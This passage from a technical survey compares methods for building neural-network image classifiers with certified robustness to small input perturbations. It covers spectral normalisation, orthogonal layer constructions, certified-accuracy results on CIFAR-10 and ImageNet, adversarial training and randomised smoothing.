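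The function |x| has a total of 4, because its slope changes by 2 and its steepness is 1 at each end. It therefore needs k = 2, although its true constant is 1. A zigzag with nine turns, also with slopes of 1 and −1, has a total of 9 × 2 + 2 = 20 and needs k = 10. Its true constant is still 1, so the certified radius is a tenth of what that constant would give, and no choice of weights can improve it.

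Huster and colleagues extend this limit to the spectral norm by arguing that the spectral norm never exceeds the largest absolute row sum, which is false for some matrices. For example, a column of two ones has a spectral norm of 1.41 and row sums of 1. The limit on ReLU under the spectral norm therefore depends on a separate proof by Anil and colleagues, which covers functions that keep a slope of 1 everywhere.

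Leino and colleagues later gave stronger support for the first claim than Huster and colleagues could. They prove that if a classifier's predictions on a finite set of images can be certified with local constants, which measure sensitivity only near each image, then another classifier makes the same predictions, and these can be certified with a single global constant. The second classifier's score grows with the distance to the decision boundary, so it is equally steep everywhere. As with the 2018 construction, the proof doesn't show that training can find this classifier.

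Experiments also suggest that the layer-by-layer bound is tighter when training takes it into account. In the small network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find after ordinary training, but only 1.4 times after Lipschitz-margin training. For networks trained with the extra class, Leino and colleagues found slopes that reached 83% of the bound on MNIST, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The remaining looseness still lowers certified accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 would have risen from 58% to 64% if the steepest slope they found had replaced the bound, though a slope found by search can't support a proof.

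The CIFAR-10 network in that experiment had a bound of 15.8, not 1. Most of its predictions could still be certified because its margins were large enough relative to that bound.

Leino and colleagues got their best figures with MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of units, and report that it gave a substantial boost, so their results don't rule out ReLU as a limitation. Their ReLU networks still matched or beat the earlier certified methods they compared against, so part of the improvement comes from the loss and part from the activation.

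Béthune and colleagues quote Huster and colleagues' 2018 remark about "representational limitations" and reply that a 1-Lipschitz function can have any decision boundary. They trained one to follow the outline of a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. But their reply concerns accuracy, whereas Huster and colleagues were worried about the size of the certificates that a layer-by-layer bound can give for a ReLU network. Béthune and colleagues also used sorting activations, which come close to what Huster and colleagues had called for, namely networks that can represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. A plain ReLU classifier with spectral normalisation, trained with default cross-entropy, lacks both the activation and the loss that made the later certificates possible.

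## Attack tests, certified results and the alternatives

A classifier without a useful certificate may still be hard to attack. Between 2018 and 2024, three groups tested whether spectral normalisation, or a penalty on spectral norms, makes such a classifier hard to attack. Their results are most useful for comparing training methods, because today's attacks may be stronger than the ones the groups used.

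### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, often makes the network much better at resisting attacks on its training images than on new ones. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) tried to narrow this gap in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*. They proved an upper limit on the error for new images under attack, and this limit falls as the layers' spectral norms fall. The limit also depends on the margin, so lowering the norms doesn't help if the margins shrink along with them.

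Their version of spectral normalisation differs from the original in two ways. It uses the norm of the full convolution instead of the flattened kernel, and it divides a layer's weights only if the norm exceeds a target. They chose the target for each network from four to six candidates, using 500 validation images. They trained and tested with three attacks:

- The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step in the direction that raises the error fastest.
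- The projected gradient method (PGM) takes 15 smaller steps and returns to the allowed distance whenever it leaves it.
- Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) sets no limit on the size of the change but charges the attacker for its squared length.

For the first two, the change usually had an ℓ2 length of 5% of the average input length, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. That implies an average input length of about 49. If pixels ranged from 0 to 1, almost every image would have to be nearly white to give that average, so Farnia and colleagues had presumably rescaled the images. The 2.44 is therefore not comparable with most certified radii.

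Here is the accuracy on test images under the 15-step ℓ2 attack, for networks trained against the same attack:

| Network and dataset | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 62% |
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 53% | 58% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 49% | 55% |
| Two hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 48% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 78% | 81% |
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 96% | 97% |

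Normalisation raised accuracy in 27 of the 32 set-ups with adversarial training and left it unchanged, to the nearest percentage point, in the other five. The WRM results probably overstate its benefit. A WRM attacker's best change is roughly proportional to the gradient, so a less sensitive network is attacked with smaller changes.

Farnia and colleagues also compared several regularisers on AlexNet with PGM training. Validation accuracy under attack was 48% with no regulariser, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with their spectral normalisation. The flattened-kernel version reached 55%. Its target norm was 1.6, but the true norms of the two convolutional layers were 7.72 and 7.45. Computing the right norm therefore seems to matter for attack results as well as for certificates.

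Normalisation added little time to adversarial training, because the attack steps take up most of the training time. On AlexNet, it lengthened PGM training by 5% and ordinary training by 24%.

These tests don't rule out masked gradients, the flaw that Athalye and colleagues found in many defences, because all three attacks follow the gradient. The ℓ2 version of PGM rescales every step to a fixed length, so a small gradient would not stop it, but a misleading one could. AlexNet's results are some evidence against masking. With normalisation, its training accuracy under the 15-step attack fell from 99% to 92%, while its test accuracy rose. If the attack had stopped working, both should have been high, so the pattern looks more like reduced overfitting.

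### A spectral penalty on its own

Farnia and colleagues also attacked an AlexNet trained on unaltered images. Spectral normalisation made it more robust to all three attacks, but adversarial training helped more, and combining the two helped most.

*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) compared Yoshida and Miyato's layer-by-layer penalty with a penalty on the network's slope at each training image. Near a given image, a ReLU network acts like a single matrix, its Jacobian, whose largest singular value is the steepest slope there. Power iteration can find this value by passing a vector forwards and backwards through the whole network, as it does through a single layer in spectral normalisation.

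Researchers compared a layer-by-layer penalty with a penalty on the network's slopes at the images, using a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They set both penalties so that accuracy on unaltered images matched that of an adversarially trained network. Under 10-step gradient attacks of various sizes, the layer-by-layer penalty gave little protection and hardly changed the slopes, while the slope penalty gave as much protection as adversarial training.

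That match arises because an iterative attack repeatedly follows the gradient, which amounts to power iteration on the Jacobian. Roth and colleagues prove that adversarial training and the slope penalty are equivalent if the attack aims to move the scores as far as possible and takes very large steps before returning to the allowed distance, and if the network is exactly linear within that distance. In their trained networks, the correspondence held approximately over the distances used in practice.

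They attribute the weakness of the layer-by-layer penalty to the fact that it discourages steepness everywhere, while a robust classifier can be flat around the images and steep in the empty space between classes. But Leino and colleagues proved that a single global constant can certify the same predictions as local ones, so this can't be an obstacle in principle. The networks also used batch normalisation, which may have contributed because it can undo a penalty on the weights, as it did in Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence against adding the penalty to a standard network, but weaker evidence against a cap that takes every layer into account.

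The local penalty needs about as much computation as adversarial training. It provides no certificate, because the slope at an image doesn't limit the slope a short distance away. Masked gradients are less of a concern here than in the 2018 tests, because the conclusions held with more attack steps. The adversarially trained and slope-penalised networks also stayed nearly linear, even in the attack's direction, so their gradients remained informative.

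#### An attack that uses no gradients

In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) used the Tangent Attack, which searches for the nearest input that the model classifies differently. The attack uses only the model's predicted class, so masked gradients can't distort its results. But the search can miss the nearest adversarial example, so the distances it finds are upper limits on the true ones. The researchers averaged the distance over 500 to 1,000 test images and used no adversarial training.

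They penalised the spectral norm of every layer except the last. They were interested in networks whose last layer gets replaced for a new task, but a more general reason to leave it out is that training can satisfy a penalty there just by shrinking all the scores, which doesn't improve robustness. In a one-hidden-layer MNIST network, leaving out the last layer gave larger distances and reduced accuracy less than penalising both layers. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two penalties performed about equally well, and both noticeably improved accuracy and distance.

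The gain in robustness was small when a network learned its features without labels. It was much larger when Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the penalty and then adapted it to CIFAR-10 without one. All versions reached 96% accuracy on unaltered images, but their robustness differed greatly. Adding a penalty during adaptation typically made the network less robust.

The ResNet-18 experiment measured something different from the experiment in which a layer-by-layer penalty barely helped, so the two results need not conflict. Yang and colleagues' penalty mostly moved the boundary away from images that had been very close to it. This raises the average distance, but an attack large enough to fool an ordinary network on almost every image may still succeed on those images.

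### Layers that keep every singular value near 1

The networks with the best certificates do more than divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Most keep all the singular values of their layers at or near 1, for the reasons that Anil, Li and their colleagues gave. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the constraint acts in the training loss, the weights or the optimiser.

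#### Parseval regularisation and Björck iteration

Parseval regularisation adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, like the orthonormal regularisation in the GAN experiments. Training balances this penalty against the classification error, so the singular values come close to 1 but may be slightly above it. A certificate therefore requires measuring the norms after training.

One gradient step on the penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces W by

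W + ½W(I − WᵀW)

which turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Björck iteration repeats this step until the values are close enough to 1. The normalised example matrix from earlier has singular values 1 and 1/3. The first stays at 1, and the second goes through 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.9985. The result approaches the orthogonal matrix with rows (0.894, −0.447) and (0.447, 0.894).

Spectral normalisation is a useful first step because the iteration always converges when the starting singular values are above 0 and no larger than 1. Each round replaces a singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which never exceeds 1 for positive s, so stopping early is safe. Even if a poor norm estimate leaves a singular value at 1.05, one round brings it to 0.996.

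#### The Cayley transform

A different approach is to let training change an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs. The Cayley transform first computes A = θ − θᵀ, so that the entries of A on opposite sides of the diagonal differ only in sign. It then computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Take θ with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the example matrix W. Then:

1. A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0).
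2. I − A has rows (1, 4) and (−4, 1).
3. I + A has rows (1, −4) and (4, 1). Its determinant is 17, so its inverse is 1/17 times the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (−4, 1).
4. Q is 1/17 times the matrix with rows (−15, 8) and (−8, −15), or about (−0.882, 0.471) and (−0.471, −0.882).

Each row has length 1, since 15² + 8² = 17², and the rows are perpendicular. An input change of (0.1, 0) becomes (−0.088, −0.047), which also has length 0.1. The diagonal entries 3 and 5 have no effect on Q. The transform uses θ only as a set of adjustable numbers, whereas Björck iteration approximates the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. In two dimensions, the transform can produce every rotation except a half turn, but no reflections.

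#### Exponential and block-reflector layers

The matrix exponential uses the same A but computes I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which for the example is a rotation by 4 radians. The full series gives an exactly orthogonal matrix, but a computer can only add finitely many terms. If A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every change by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). This factor is 1.008 for a = 0.5 but 8.06 for a = 4, so large entries need many more terms.

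A block-reflector layer uses the matrix I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses every direction in the span of θ's columns and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If θ is the single column (3, 4), the matrix has rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). θ must have fewer columns than rows, because every invertible square θ gives −I, so training could not change the matrix.

#### Almost-orthogonal rescaling

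Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the matching row of θᵀθ. The result never has a spectral norm above 1, and computing it needs no iteration or matrix inverse. For the example matrix, both sums are 45, so the method gives the same result as spectral normalisation. But it turns a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 into the identity, whereas spectral normalisation would give diagonal entries of 1 and 0.1. The method doesn't force the layer to be orthogonal, though Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that such layers end up nearly orthogonal after training for certificates.

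#### Optimising on the set of orthogonal matrices

All the conversions above happen inside the network, so training has to pass gradients back through them. *LipNeXt* instead starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Each update removes the part of the gradient that would lead away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then multiplies the weights by the exponential of the small remaining step.

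The exponential is easy to approximate when the steps are small. With a = 0.03, stopping the series after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches by only one part in ten million too much. These errors add up to about 1% over 100,000 updates if they all point the same way, so Hu and colleagues reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

No known version of this method works directly on convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges and a stride of one pixel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. *LipNeXt* therefore has no convolutions. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and then multiplies by the matrix's transpose.

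#### What each method costs

| Method | Singular values | Extra work in training | Extra work at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | largest at 1 | one round of power iteration per update | none |
| Parseval | close to 1, no strict cap | penalty or a few correction steps | none |
| Björck | approach 1 from below | several matrix products per run | none once stored |
| Cayley | all 1 | a matrix inverse per run | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
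| Exponential | all 1 with enough terms | a series of matrix products per run | the series again, for convolutions |
| Block reflector | all 1 | inverse of a smaller matrix per run | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| Almost-orthogonal | at most 1 | one matrix product per run | none once stored |
| Orthogonal optimiser | all 1, apart from rounding | at most five matrix products per update | none |

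Cayley and block-reflector layers need more computation when they are convolutional, because the conversion has to run separately for every frequency of the image. The speed gap with ordinary networks may be narrowing. *Orthogonium* (2025) presents a PyTorch library of orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers and reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions on ImageNet.

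### Certified accuracy today

Hu and colleagues collected CIFAR-10 results from networks trained without extra images. The ℓ2 radii are 36/255 ≈ 0.141, 72/255 ≈ 0.282 and 108/255 ≈ 0.424.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| Exponential (SOC) | 27 | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
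| Almost-orthogonal | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, uses block-reflector layers. No network in the table is best on every measure. The almost-orthogonal network has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius but the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. Enlarging LipNeXt raised accuracy on unaltered images and at the smallest radius but lowered it at the other two radii. A claim of "state-of-the-art certified accuracy" should therefore include the radius, and preferably the accuracy on unaltered images too.

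None of these networks uses plain spectral normalisation. LiResNet comes closest, because it estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block by power iteration and penalises the product of these constants. Its results are within a percentage point of BRONet's in every column, so controlling the top singular value can evidently produce competitive certificates if the architecture and loss are suited to certification.

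#### How much the construction matters

The networks in the table differ in size, loss and training, so their results can't isolate the effect of the layer type. Lai and colleagues' results with added training images, which *LipNeXt* reproduces, allow a closer comparison. They cover seven kinds of network, including some with Cayley, exponential or block-reflector layers and one with a Lipschitz penalty, all with 59 to 83 million parameters. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, and the network with the penalty reached 78.1%.

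Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius. They cite a systematic comparison of memory, speed and certified accuracy by Prach and colleagues (2024), and take from it the finding that a shortcut around the layer, as in the convex potential layer, improves performance.

Training data made a bigger difference than the type of layer. Adding images generated by a diffusion model raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. With the added images, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 81.7%, and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images. According to Brau and colleagues, one study found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. If so, each further five-point gain requires doubling the data again.

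#### ImageNet

Certified accuracy is much lower on ImageNet, where a network has to choose among 1,000 classes. Here are BRONet's results at a radius of 36/255, beside those of the largest LipNeXt:

| Network | Parameters | Added images | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

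LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when neither network uses added images, but only half a point higher than that of the BRONet that does use them. LipNeXt also has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate 2-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1. It certified 22.4% of the images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 41.0%.

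These radii are small for images of this size. At the common resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, a radius of 1 covers a change of only about two thirds of a brightness step in every colour value, and a radius of 36/255 covers less than a tenth of a step.

There is also some doubt about such figures because the proofs behind them ignore rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even from a formally verified certifier that computes its bounds exactly, because the network rounds its results. An attacker who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray corrects for this by separately bounding how much rounding can change the scores. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's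 Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A strict guarantee would have to include the rounding, though LipNeXt's published figures may still be correct.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy under attack. Its training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimate that this accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations.

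LipNeXt's 81.7% can't be compared directly with the 74%, because it is certified, for ℓ2 changes of at most 0.141, whereas the 74% is empirical. The permitted changes are probably very different too, since the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's radius. Comparing the two networks' robustness fairly would require running the same attack on both.

Adversarial training can't guarantee robustness, as Luo and colleagues also stress, because it only approximates the worst change to each image. If training misses a harmful change, the network never learns to resist it.

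#### Certifying by majority vote

Randomised smoothing does provide certificates, and it works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a noisy copy lands in the most common and second most common class. The certified ℓ2 radius is

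(σ/2) · (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The certificate holds for the vote, not for the underlying classifier. Brau and colleagues explain that it is in effect a Lipschitz guarantee. However erratic the classifier is, averaging over the noise limits the change in z(p₁) to at most 1/σ times the distance the image moves. Spectral normalisation gets this kind of limit by constraining the weights instead of adding noise.

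Nobody can compute p₁ exactly, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose σ is 0.5, the required confidence is 99.9%, and the network assigns every noisy copy to the same class. Then 100 copies certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies 1.23, and 100,000 copies 1.91. Each copy requires a full run of the network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one run per image. More noise also increases the radius, but only if the classifier can still recognise the noisy images.

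### Which method suits which purpose

Someone who wants a fast, deterministic proof of robustness for every prediction has good reason to use a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin loss and layers that keep their singular values near 1. The drawbacks are lower accuracy on unaltered images and a small ℓ2 radius. LiResNet's results suggest that a carefully designed penalty is a reasonable alternative to strict orthogonality. Plain spectral normalisation also gives valid certificates if the norms are correct, but a deep ReLU network is then likely to leave much of its allowed slope unused.

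Randomised smoothing suits people who can't change the network's architecture, or who use a transformer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing is a poor fit for systems that must respond quickly.

Adversarial training is the natural choice if resistance to practical attacks matters more than proof, especially for ℓ∞ changes of the usual size. Spectral normalisation is worth trying alongside it, since it helped in most of the set-ups Farnia and colleagues tested and took little extra time. The true norm of the convolution is preferable to the norm of the flattened kernel, and a target tuned on validation images is preferable to a fixed cap of 1.

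Plain spectral normalisation is often enough when the goal isn't a robust classifier. A GAN discriminator needs stable gradients but no certificate. Other systems need only an upper limit on how far a function can stretch distances. Brau and colleagues describe audio software that simulates an analogue circuit with neural networks and repeats a calculation until the result settles. It is certain to settle if the calculation's Lipschitz constant is below 1. Capping the true norm of every layer can ensure this, even if some singular values are small.
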